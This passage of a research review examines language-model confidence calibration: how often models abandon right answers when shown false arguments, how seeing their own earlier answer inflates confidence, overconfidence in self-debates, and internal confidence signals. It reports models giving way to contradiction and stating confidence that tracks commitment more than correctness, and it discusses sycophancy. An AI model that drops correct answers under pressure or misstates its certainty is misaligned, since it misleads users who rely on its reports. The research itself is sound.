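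Nikeghbal and colleagues showed models each other's ten-sentence arguments and measured how often answers changed. The model reading the argument accounted for 77% of the variation, and the model that wrote it accounted for 12%. Llama 3.1 8B was the easiest to persuade and the least persuasive. GPT-5.1 was among the hardest to persuade and wrote more of the most effective arguments than any other model.

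The content of an argument still matters. When the researchers used the argument that had changed the most models' answers on each question, the average rose from 50.2% to 61.5%. Part of that gain comes from the selection itself, because they chose the arguments by their success against these same seven models.

Models abandoned right answers in 80.8% of challenges about moral disputes and 20.9% of those about elementary mathematics, where a model can redo the calculation. They also changed their answers more often on questions where their first answers contained more hedging, so a changed answer may partly reflect earlier doubt.

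Nikeghbal and colleagues wanted to test the effect of arguments without the social pressure of a user who says "I think you're wrong", but their prompt keeps some of that pressure. They tell the model that the reasoning supports another choice and ask, "Given this new reasoning, what is then the correct answer?", which hints that the answer should change. They also have no control in which the model gets the question again without an argument, so the experiment can't show how many answers would change because of the wording alone.

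Labelling the argument as the model's own raised the average by 7.1 points. However, the label's wording, "when you were asked the same question", is misleading because it suggests that the model had already freely reached a different answer. The researchers had told it to defend that option. A model that really had given two different answers to one question would have good reason to be less confident, so some of the extra changes may be a sensible response to false information.

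### What these changes reveal about confidence

The experiment shows that a model can write a persuasive objection to a right answer and then change its answer in response. It doesn't show how well confidence tracks correctness, because it measures only changes of answer. A drop in confidence from 95% to 55% counts as no change, while a drop from 51% to 49% counts as a change. The models also ran with their reasoning modes off, though the prompt allowed them to think before answering. With reasoning on, the models might have checked the arguments more carefully.

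The larger gap is that nobody challenged a wrong answer, so the table gives the share of right answers a model keeps (a) but not the share of wrong answers it keeps (b). GPT-5.1 kept 77% of its right answers. If it would also keep 77% of its wrong ones, whether it keeps an answer doesn't help predict whether the answer is right. If it would keep only 20% of them, using that decision as a confidence signal would give an AUROC of 0.78.

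The missing figure hardly matters for Llama 3.1 8B, the most easily persuaded model, which kept only 2.7% of its right answers when challenged. Even if it abandoned every wrong answer, its AUROC could not exceed 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, so its response to the challenge would barely separate right answers from wrong ones.

The first stage also gives evidence on whether a model should be more confident when it fails to find an objection. The prompt let a model refuse if it could not give any unhedged reasoning for the wrong option. GPT-5.1 refused 0.1% of the time, so its ability to argue against an answer was almost no evidence that the answer was wrong. Llama 3.1 8B refused 41.3% of the time, but slightly more often on questions it got wrong (43.3%) than on those it got right (40.5%).

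Five of the seven models refused more often on questions they got right, as expected if failing to find an argument is informative about correctness. The biggest difference was for Qwen3.5 4B, which refused 12.3% of the time on questions it got right and 6.1% on those it got wrong. Using its refusals to predict correctness gives an AUROC of only 0.53. Much of the difference may also come from the experiment's design. When a model answers wrongly, one of the three wrong options is its own answer, which it should be willing to defend. That alone would cut Qwen3.5 4B's refusal rate by about a third, from 12.3% to 8.2%.

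### Hiding the model's earlier answer

A model may stick to its answer because it still rates it as correct, or because seeing the answer in the conversation influences it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, separated these explanations by hiding the answer from the model. Their main tests used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options.

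A second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". A model has no memory beyond the text it receives, so the replacement removed the answer completely, which researchers can't do with people. The review experiment described earlier tried to hide only the confidence rating. The prompt also included a verdict from a fictional second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, from 50% to 100%. Because the researchers invented this adviser, they could make it agree or disagree on any question, or hide its verdict.

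Showing Gemma its earlier answer raised its confidence in that answer by an average of 21 points, although the answer contained no new information. Gemma also changed fewer of its answers (13.1%, down from 32.5%). The average shift in confidence is large compared with the usual effect of wording. When Meyer and colleagues reworded a request for confidence, only 4% to 9% of ratings moved by 20 points or more.

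Three further tests help explain the pull of an earlier answer:

- When the prompt credited the visible answer to a different model, the pull disappeared. Gemma changed 33.2% of the answers it could see and 31.3% of those it couldn't.
- Gemma wasn't just copying. When the researchers replaced its answer to a very easy question with the wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer.
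- The pull remained when the prompt contained all the facts needed, using 400 made-up cities and their latitudes. It therefore doesn't depend on the model having to recall facts from training.

### How much should a disagreement count?

Because the prompt states the adviser's accuracy, Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much Gemma's confidence should fall. With two options, let p be its confidence before the advice and q the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees:

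P(right | adviser disagrees) = p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q)

Under this formula, a model that is 80% confident should drop to 63% when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. When the adviser disagreed and Gemma's earlier answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should, which in this example would be a drop to 37%. When the adviser agreed, it moved 1.1 times as far as it should. The ratios for disagreement were 3.40 for the larger Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o.

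These averages should be read with caution because a ratio becomes very large when the correct change is close to zero. The confidence levels at which Gemma switched answers are easier to interpret. According to the formula, a model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. When the adviser was 70% accurate, Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 96%. The cut-off was 92% when the adviser was 60% accurate, and 77% when the adviser was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss.

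The next table shows how far the models' final confidence in their first answer was from the Bayesian standard, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean too much confidence and negative numbers too little.

| Adviser | Gemma 3 12B, answer hidden | Gemma 3 12B, answer shown | GPT-4o, answer hidden | GPT-4o, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no verdict | +0.1 | +21.0 | −15.4 | +13.6 |
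| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 | −1.5 | +4.7 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | +8.6 | −31.2 | −25.0 |

When Gemma saw both its own answer and a disagreement, its confidence was only 8.6 points too high, because two large errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Disagreement affected GPT-4o much more than seeing its earlier answer did. When the adviser disagreed, GPT-4o changed 87.9% of its answers if it couldn't see them and 83.8% if it could. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was more like Gemma, changing 81.8% of its answers when they were hidden and 36.2% when they were visible. The researchers couldn't measure o1-preview's confidence because OpenAI doesn't release the model's probabilities.

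The adviser gave a verdict without reasons, so these results show how models react to being contradicted rather than how they judge an argument. The Bayesian standard also uses the adviser's accuracy as stated in the prompt, not its actual accuracy. The fictitious adviser disagreed with both right and wrong answers. Gemma got about three quarters of such questions right, so an adviser that always disagreed would have been right about a quarter of the time. The experiment therefore can't show whether genuine criticism would lower confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones.

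### Presenting the answer as the user's

The same effect appears in the comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues described earlier, which presented exam options as either the model's own or the user's. They asked for confidence in three ways. The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were when the option was presented as the model's own. The figures for the six open models are averages.

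| How the researchers measured confidence | Open models: confidence (points) | Open models: ECE | GPT-5.2: confidence (points) | GPT-5.2: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | +15.8 | +0.098 | +7.6 | +0.077 |
| Stated percentage | +18.1 | +0.179 | +11.2 | +0.087 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 | +0.261 | +22.2 | +0.113 |

The bias in stated percentages was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but less than two for Llama 3.1 70B. The pattern also appeared on other tasks, with ECE for stated percentages higher by an average of 0.080 on arithmetic problems, 0.063 on common misconceptions and 0.148 on exam questions without listed options.

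Across the open models, attributing the option to the user lowered stated confidence and expected calibration error (ECE) by almost the same amount. This would also happen if an overconfident model lowered its confidence uniformly across all its answers.

For a group of wrong options, models gave almost no confidence when the option was presented as the user's but up to 60% when it was presented as their own. If this happens more often with wrong options than with right ones, presenting a model's answer as the user's would also improve AUROC.

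The result also complicates a common explanation, that models give way when challenged because they are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with users. A purely sycophantic model would be more confident in the user's answer than in its own, but these models were more confident in their own.

### A debate between two copies of one model

In a debate, a model reads objections to its side while defending it. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) had ten models debate policy over three rounds. After each round, each model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

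Policy questions have no answer key, but the two debaters' chances of winning must add up to 100%. When both debaters are copies of the same model, neither has an advantage in ability. The two sides' confidence ratings should therefore average 50% in every round.

| What the copies knew | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about their chances | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| That their chance of winning was 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

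When the two copies weren't told their chances, their ratings added up to about 128% after the first round and 150% after the third. This rise violates the rule described earlier that evidence can't be expected to move confidence in one direction. A strong speech should raise one side's rating and lower the other's by the same amount, but both sides' ratings tended to rise. Telling the copies that they had equal chances corrected their first ratings but didn't prevent the later rise.

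Prompting debaters to consider why their opponent could win reduced the rise in their confidence to about 3 points. This is the closest test here to asking a model for objections to its own position, and it was more effective than only letting the model read its opponent's objections. The correct average confidence is 50%, so a smaller rise is an improvement in calibration. However, it doesn't show whether the debaters got better at recognising which side was winning. They also estimated their chance of winning a debate, which isn't the probability that an answer is right.

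### Debates about questions with right answers

*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) tested debates between Qwen3 32B and a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, using 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model answered, and the other looked for flaws in its reasoning. If they disagreed, the first model could defend its answer or change it, and the second then gave a final reply.

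Unlike in the experiment with arguments written on request, the critic here could agree with the answer, and the answer could be wrong. Debate corrected far more answers than it made wrong. Qwen's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% and the DeepSeek model's from 78.0% to 87.5%. In 577 cases, debate led to the right answer after the first model had given a wrong one with more than 90% confidence. Objections from a different model can therefore help show whether an answer is correct, although the study didn't test whether using the same computing time to generate repeated answers would have helped as much.

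At first, the models' stated confidence was about as high on wrong answers as on right ones, and it never fell below 60%. A model's confidence didn't fall when it defended its answer against criticism, and when it gave in, it often became more confident in the new answer than it had been in the old one. Models were more likely to change their answer when their opponent stated higher confidence, but it isn't clear whether they responded to that confidence or to a better argument.

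The prompt told the first speaker to be confident, which probably explains some of the high ratings. That instruction doesn't easily explain why confidence rose after a model had just given up an answer, since learning that it was wrong, or at least that a capable opponent disagreed, gave it some reason for caution. Disagreement between the models may be a more useful guide to which answers to check than their final confidence. The models disagreed more often on harder questions, from 7% of the easiest type to about a quarter of the hardest.

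### How a model can be both stubborn and easily persuaded

These results seem to conflict. Models become more confident when they see their own answers and while they argue for an assigned side, yet many abandon a right answer after reading one false sentence. Kumaran and colleagues explain this with two simultaneous biases, in which models give too much weight both to their own answers and to anything that contradicts those answers. Which bias is stronger depends on the model and the prompt.

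A model has more confidence in an answer when the prompt presents it as the model's own, and it also abandons its answer more often when an opposing argument is presented that way. In ordinary self-criticism, the model produces both the answer and the objections, so the first effect favors keeping the answer and the second favors abandoning it. Nobody has measured their combined effect on stated confidence.

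The experiments also give the model different tasks. Copies in a debate write new arguments for their side in every round, while the models in the experiment with false arguments gave an answer and then read an unanswered case against it. Writing a defence may raise confidence, just as writing a case for the opponent's victory seems to hold it down. If so, a model told to list objections and then answer each one could end up more confident than a model told only to list them, even if the objections are the same.

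The two biases may also help explain why the earlier self-review experiments had conflicting results. A model told to find flaws in a fresh session no longer treats the answer as its own and is prompted to criticize it, so both biases should lower its confidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's confidence rose anyway, perhaps because its reviews contained little criticism to overweight.

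## What reasoning text and internal signals reveal

Most experiments so far compare the confidence a model states under different prompts, which reveals little about how the model arrives at that number. Further evidence comes from the reasoning a model writes before giving the number and the activity inside the network as it writes. If doubts in the text track errors better than the stated confidence does, the stated confidence leaves out information the model has already written down. If the stated confidence depends mainly on something the network computed while answering, objections written afterwards may hardly affect it, however good they are.

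### Beliefs that move in a predictable direction

Under the rule on expected confidence, a starting belief should give no clue to the direction in which reasoning will move it. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this rule into a test that needs no answer key. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.) They measure beliefs on many questions before and after a step of reasoning, then fit a straight line:

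Δb = β₁ · b + β₀ + ε

Here b is the starting probability of "yes", Δb is the change in it, and ε is the part of that change the line doesn't explain. The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁, and should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to beliefs that start low, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.04, the gap between an 80% belief and a 50% belief grows by 1.2 percentage points in the first step. If the 50% belief stays where it is, the 80% belief reaches 94% after ten steps without any new evidence.

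The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasts, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite strangers to change their minds, and whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, question type and prompt.

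One prompt is close to a request for objections. It instructs the model to "always consider the possibility that you may be wrong" and to be cautious about reinforcing its existing beliefs. The table compares step-by-step reasoning with and without this instruction.

| Model | Forecasts, no instruction | Forecasts, told to be critical | Opinions, no instruction | Opinions, told to be critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
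| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.116 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.007 | 0.121 | 0.120 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.142 | 0.115 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.104 | 0.116 |
| Average | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.100 | 0.095 |

The instruction lowered the average score on forecasts, but nearly all of the drop came from Gemini. Without Gemini, the averages are 0.022 and 0.021. Across all questions, He and colleagues found no significant difference, and they suggest training has already given models most of what such a prompt could add. The opposite instruction, to argue only for the existing belief, raised the score on forecasts for five of the six models.

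Forecasts were less accurate in set-ups where the score was further from zero. On the fitted line for step-by-step forecasts, a score of zero goes with a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the score a forecaster gets by always saying 50%, while a score of 0.04 goes with a Brier score worse than 0.25. For the conference papers, He and colleagues could not show the same link, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy. A positive score isn't always harmful. If a model's first beliefs are too cautious, moving them away from 50% is predictable and also makes them more accurate.

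GPT-4o inferred these beliefs by reading the models' reasoning and assigning a probability after each step. Its ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters, so the text evidently does lean towards its starting point, though the models' own stated confidence might not.

The score would also miss the simplest failure of self-criticism, a uniform drop in confidence. If objections lowered a model's confidence in each of its own answers by 30 points, the slope would be zero because β₀ would account for the whole drop, even though the drop was predictable. A study that applied the score to self-criticism would therefore also have to report the average change in confidence.

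### Phrases of doubt

Reasoning models often write "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps". In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) examined whether such phrases go with lower confidence. Nine open models reasoned about 21,500 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and reading. The researchers added "So, the answer is" to the end of the reasoning and measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the option it chose. They then predicted that confidence from the frequency of phrases of one to five words, using a regression method that gives a weight of zero to phrases that don't help the prediction.

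Some phrases of doubt were associated with lower confidence and others with higher confidence. "Perhaps" and "mistake" were associated with lower confidence in several models, as was "really stuck", very strongly, in a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. But "wait" and "hmm" were associated with higher confidence in a Llama model trained the same way, possibly because they often introduce a check that the answer then passes. The same phrase was often associated with higher confidence in one model and lower confidence in another. The paper's discussion lists "perhaps" among the expressions that raise confidence in the Qwen and Llama models, but its table of weights shows the word lowering confidence in both. Some phrases probably just identify a type of question, such as "km upstream", which comes from word problems about boats and was associated with lower confidence.

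Ozaki and colleagues also used the phrases to predict whether answers were right. Most of the phrases with the largest weights for confidence had no weight for accuracy. Exceptions included "alternatively" in Nvidia's Nemotron and "perhaps" in both Nemotron and the Llama model, which were associated with both wrong answers and low confidence. So a few expressions of doubt helped predict wrong answers, but the models' confidence already partly reflected them.

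To test whether the phrases affect confidence, the researchers told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence, and in a separate run told it to use them. Each cell gives ECE, then accuracy.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to avoid the phrases | Told to use the phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen trained on R1 | 0.334, 63% | 0.318, 63% | 0.312, 62% |
| Llama trained on R1 | 0.245, 62% | 0.079, 25% | 0.267, 49% |
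| Qwen3 | 0.198, 76% | 0.166, 83% | 0.167, 82% |
| Nemotron | 0.415, 51% | 0.334, 55% | 0.409, 50% |
| Phi-4 | 0.199, 80% | 0.194, 73% | 0.209, 71% |
| GPT-oss | 0.191, 78% | 0.191, 80% | 0.197, 79% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.121, 38% | 0.146, 28% | 0.148, 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.329, 27% | 0.205, 50% | 0.245, 30% |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285, 66% | 0.128, 65% | 0.132, 25% |

If the phrases cause overconfidence, avoiding them should lower ECE and using them should raise it. Avoiding them did lower ECE for seven of the nine models, but using them also lowered it for five. The Llama model trained on R1 had the largest improvement, but its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing among four options. Phi-4 mini gives the best evidence for the method. Its ECE more than halved and its AUROC rose from 0.509 to 0.711, while its accuracy hardly changed.

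Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the phrases causally affect confidence. The results support a weaker claim, that instructions about wording change how a model reasons. A model that has to avoid a phrase writes different reasoning, and either the missing phrase or the new reasoning could change its confidence. A run in which models avoid five unrelated phrases would help separate the two explanations.

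### Reasoning before and checking after

Ordinary reasoning tends to make models more confident, including when they are wrong. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) had seven models, the most capable of them GPT-4o, answer about 15,000 exam questions twice, first directly and then with step-by-step reasoning. Confidence, again measured as the probability of the chosen option, rose for every model, and rose more on wrong answers than on right ones.

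Reasoning also raised accuracy, which could justify some of the extra confidence. The fairest comparison therefore uses only questions where a model chose the same option both times, because its accuracy on those cannot change. ECE on these questions rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. On the full set of questions, GPT-4o's ECE fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11, because it answered more of them correctly.

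Confidence can rise more on wrong answers than on right ones without becoming worse at separating them. As with falls in confidence, an equal change to every logit can produce this difference without changing the order of the answers. Only a fall in AUROC would show that reasoning had made the separation worse.

Even poor reasoning can raise confidence. One model was asked which of four options was not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its reasoning described all four as symptoms. It then chose the right option, a slow heartbeat, with about 10 points more confidence than when it had answered directly. Fu and colleagues attribute the general effect to how models predict each word from the text before it, so that a case for an option makes that option more likely. Mei and colleagues found that longer reasoning had a similar effect on o3-mini's stated confidence in its wrong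 answers, so the problem extends beyond option probabilities.

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer after reaching it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, studied these checks on mathematics problems in two open reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ. DeepSeek R1 corrected only five wrong answers this way, and all five corrections were to formatting. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and replaced three right answers with wrong ones. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added little to it.

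More useful objections were rare. In one, DeepSeek R1 found both a contradiction in its work and what it needed to change. The problem gave part of a triangle an area of 288, but the coordinates R1 was using gave the whole triangle an area of 81. R1 worked out that the coordinates were only for drawing the diagram, and started again.

Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off the text after that answer and prompted the model, with instructions and examples, to explain its failure, consider what would have happened had it acted differently, and change its strategy. This led to the right answer in 43 cases. The models can therefore do much better than their usual checks suggest. However, the researchers tried this only on wrong answers, so the result doesn't show how often the same prompt would make a model change a right answer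 to a wrong one.

Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on MiniMax-M2 and found its self-monitoring more effective, so newer models may check themselves better. Their evidence is about whether checks improve answers, which is a harder test than whether checks make stated confidence more accurate. A model could detect a real problem and fail to solve it, and lower stated confidence would still be justified.

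### A classifier that reads the objections

iMAD, a system for deciding when several copies of a model should debate a question, uses a model's objections more directly. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, built it because debates are expensive and sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. The model first answers and explains its reasoning. It then has to argue against its own answer, and the prompt tells it that this "is not optional". Finally, it confirms an answer and states its confidence in both the original position and the opposing one.

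A separate program turns the reply into 41 numbers. Some count hedging words such as "maybe", words of certainty, and words of contrast such as "however". Others measure how readable the text is and how complex its sentences are. The 41 numbers also include the model's stated confidences. A small neural network combines them all into a score, and a low score triggers a debate. The network was trained on two other sets of questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

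The published results for Gemini 2.0 Flash can be used to check how well this decision tracks correctness. For each question, Fan and colleagues recorded whether the model's first answer was right and whether a debate would have changed that. The table shows the share of each group that the classifier sent to a debate. The last column treats skipping the debate as high confidence and holding it as low confidence.

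| Questions | Wrong, debate fixes it | Wrong, debate does not fix it | Right, debate spoils it | Right, debate keeps it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 60% | 9% | 26% | 5% | 0.64 |
| General exams | 49% | 8% | 26% | 3% | 0.63 |
| School arithmetic | 85% | 28% | 19% | 1% | 0.81 |
| Images needing outside knowledge | 53% | 0% | 18% | 1% | 0.60 |
| General images | 47% | 3% | 7% | 3% | 0.59 |
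| School science with images | 72% | 0% | 20% | 4% | 0.68 |

The decision was better than chance on every set, and much better on arithmetic, where a model can redo the calculation. But the classifier mostly picked out answers that a debate would change. On five of the six sets, it was more likely to send a right answer to a debate that would make it wrong than a wrong answer to a debate that would leave it wrong. This suits iMAD's purpose, because a debate wastes computation on errors that it won't fix. It also means that a model's objections and confidences may show how unsettled an answer is but be little help in finding errors the model firmly believes.

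It is harder to establish whether the objections add anything to the stated confidence. Fan and colleagues estimated how much each of the 41 features influenced the classifier. Several features of the written objections ranked near the top, but the estimated influences are tiny, typically between 0.00002 and 0.00006. If they are on the same scale as the classifier's score, which runs from 0 to 1, all 41 features together would move the score by less than 0.003 on average, and their ranking would mean little.

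The most relevant ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a system) took out the instruction to argue against the answer. The whole system's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 77.6% on arithmetic and by 0.9 to 2.4 points on the other datasets. That instruction gives the model a chance to change its answer and makes it produce both objections and a stated confidence in the opposing position. Losing any of these could explain the drop.

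iMAD also beat a method that holds a debate whenever stated confidence is below 0.8, by 2.8 points on medical exams and 12.2 on arithmetic. This comparison favours iMAD, because its classifier learned from graded answers while the other method used a fixed cut-off. None of the ablations removes the stated confidences and keeps the text, or the reverse. Training one classifier on the confidences alone and another on the confidences and the text would answer the question directly.

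Even then, a gain would not show that the objections were sound, because the features measure an objection's style, not what it claims. An objection about a failed multiplication and one about vaguely ambiguous wording could have nearly the same feature values.

### Confidence formed along with the answer

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can examine where its stated confidence comes from. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its computation at each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so what it computes at the end of an answer cannot depend on a request that comes afterwards.

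Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used this fact to find out when Gemma 3 27B forms its confidence in an answer to a trivia question. The model might work out a rating only when the prompt asks for one, or it might evaluate the answer automatically and store the result for later. The evidence favoured automatic evaluation, with the result stored at the line break just after the answer.

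In one experiment, researchers shifted the activity at the line break towards the pattern typical of high or low confidence, and the rating that followed moved in the same direction. The effect peaked in earlier layers at the line break than at the position just before the rating, which fits a signal that travels from the line break to that later position. In another experiment, they copied the line-break activity from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. Copying between two high-confidence answers did not cause this drop.

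The stored signal only partly determines the rating. When the researchers disrupted the network's access to the answer, confidence collapsed, and restoring the line-break activity recovered only part of it. In the main experiments, they also prevented the model from writing any reasoning before its rating. They found similar evidence in Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small. However, Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind led this study and the three that follow, so the broader conclusions rely heavily on one group's work.

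### What the stored signal predicts

If the network has already evaluated an answer, that evaluation may determine the result of a later check. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its answers to about 7,200 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. These rates imply that an accepted answer has an 82% chance of being right, up from 75.5% before the check, and a rejected one has a 16% chance. Treated as a two-level confidence score, the verdict has an AUROC of 0.65, lower than the 0.74 of the confidence Gemma had already stated.

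A "no" from Gemma was strong evidence that an answer was wrong, but Gemma rarely said "no", and a "yes" was only weak evidence that an answer was right. Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers the researchers supplied than its own, as one would expect from the argument about shared blind spots.

For wrong answers, the activity at the line break predicted whether Gemma would accept or reject them with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of stated confidence and other outward signals. These figures measure how well the signals predict Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer is right. The result suggests that Gemma's internal state largely determined the outcome of the check before Gemma was prompted to make one.

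The researchers also let Gemma answer again, and accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, stated confidence and the other outward signals did not predict whether the new answer would be right (AUROC 0.48). The line-break activity predicted this weakly (0.61). As with iMAD, there seems to be some information about which errors a model can fix, but here stated confidence does not reflect it.

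Stated confidence may reflect a model's commitment to its answer more than the answer's correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then decide whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The main analysis covered GPT-4o, two Gemma models and Qwen 3 on two sets of questions. When models chose a confidence category such as "almost certain", the rating predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65. Its AUROC for the later decision was higher in every case, by 0.05 to 0.26. The probabilities that the models gave to their chosen options predicted correctness better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, and mostly did not predict the decision better than they predicted correctness.

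Some of this gap is unsurprising because the model makes both judgements by looking at the same answer, so they can share the same mistakes. When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain, the remainder still predicted the decision but was close to chance at predicting correctness. This doesn't rule out shared mistakes, but it means much of the variation in stated confidence was of little use for finding errors. The gap between predicting commitment and predicting correctness also appeared in four reasoning models, including a preview of Gemini 3 Flash.

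Internal confidence also affects what models do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Gemma 3 27B answered multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. Gemma abstained less often when the researchers raised its internal confidence signal and more often when they lowered it. They had found that signal by comparing questions on which Gemma strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions on which it had only a weak preference. The signal may therefore include a tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer, although after further analysis the researchers attributed most of the effect to changes in confidence.

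### What this predicts for objections written afterwards

If a model only retrieved a stored rating, objections written after the answer would not change its stated confidence. In the prompting experiments, o3-mini lowered its confidence when asked to find flaws, so retrieval alone cannot explain stated confidence in general.

A weaker version is more plausible. The stored evaluation may influence the objections, so that a model writes more serious objections to answers it already doubts. Having few objections would then go with high confidence, but only because both came from the same earlier evaluation. The objections would add nothing to the rating, and AUROC would stay about the same. Claude's reviews of its wrong chemistry answer fit this account, since it reported no significant flaws and became more confident.

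Objections should improve how well stated confidence tracks correctness more when they require a new calculation, such as squaring 29.445 to check the square root of 867, because the stored evaluation cannot include a result the model has not yet worked out. AUROC should therefore rise more on arithmetic and code than on questions about a person's year of birth.

In the internal experiments described here, models give a rating, give a yes-or-no verdict or decide to abstain, so the experiments do not test these predictions for written objections. Researchers could test them directly by using the same methods on an open model. After the model answered and wrote its objections, they would keep the final rating from drawing on the objections in one run and on the stored evaluation in another. They could also replace the objections with ones the model had written against a different answer to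 the same question. If the replacements lowered confidence just as much, the model would be responding to the presence of objections rather than to their specific criticisms of its answer.
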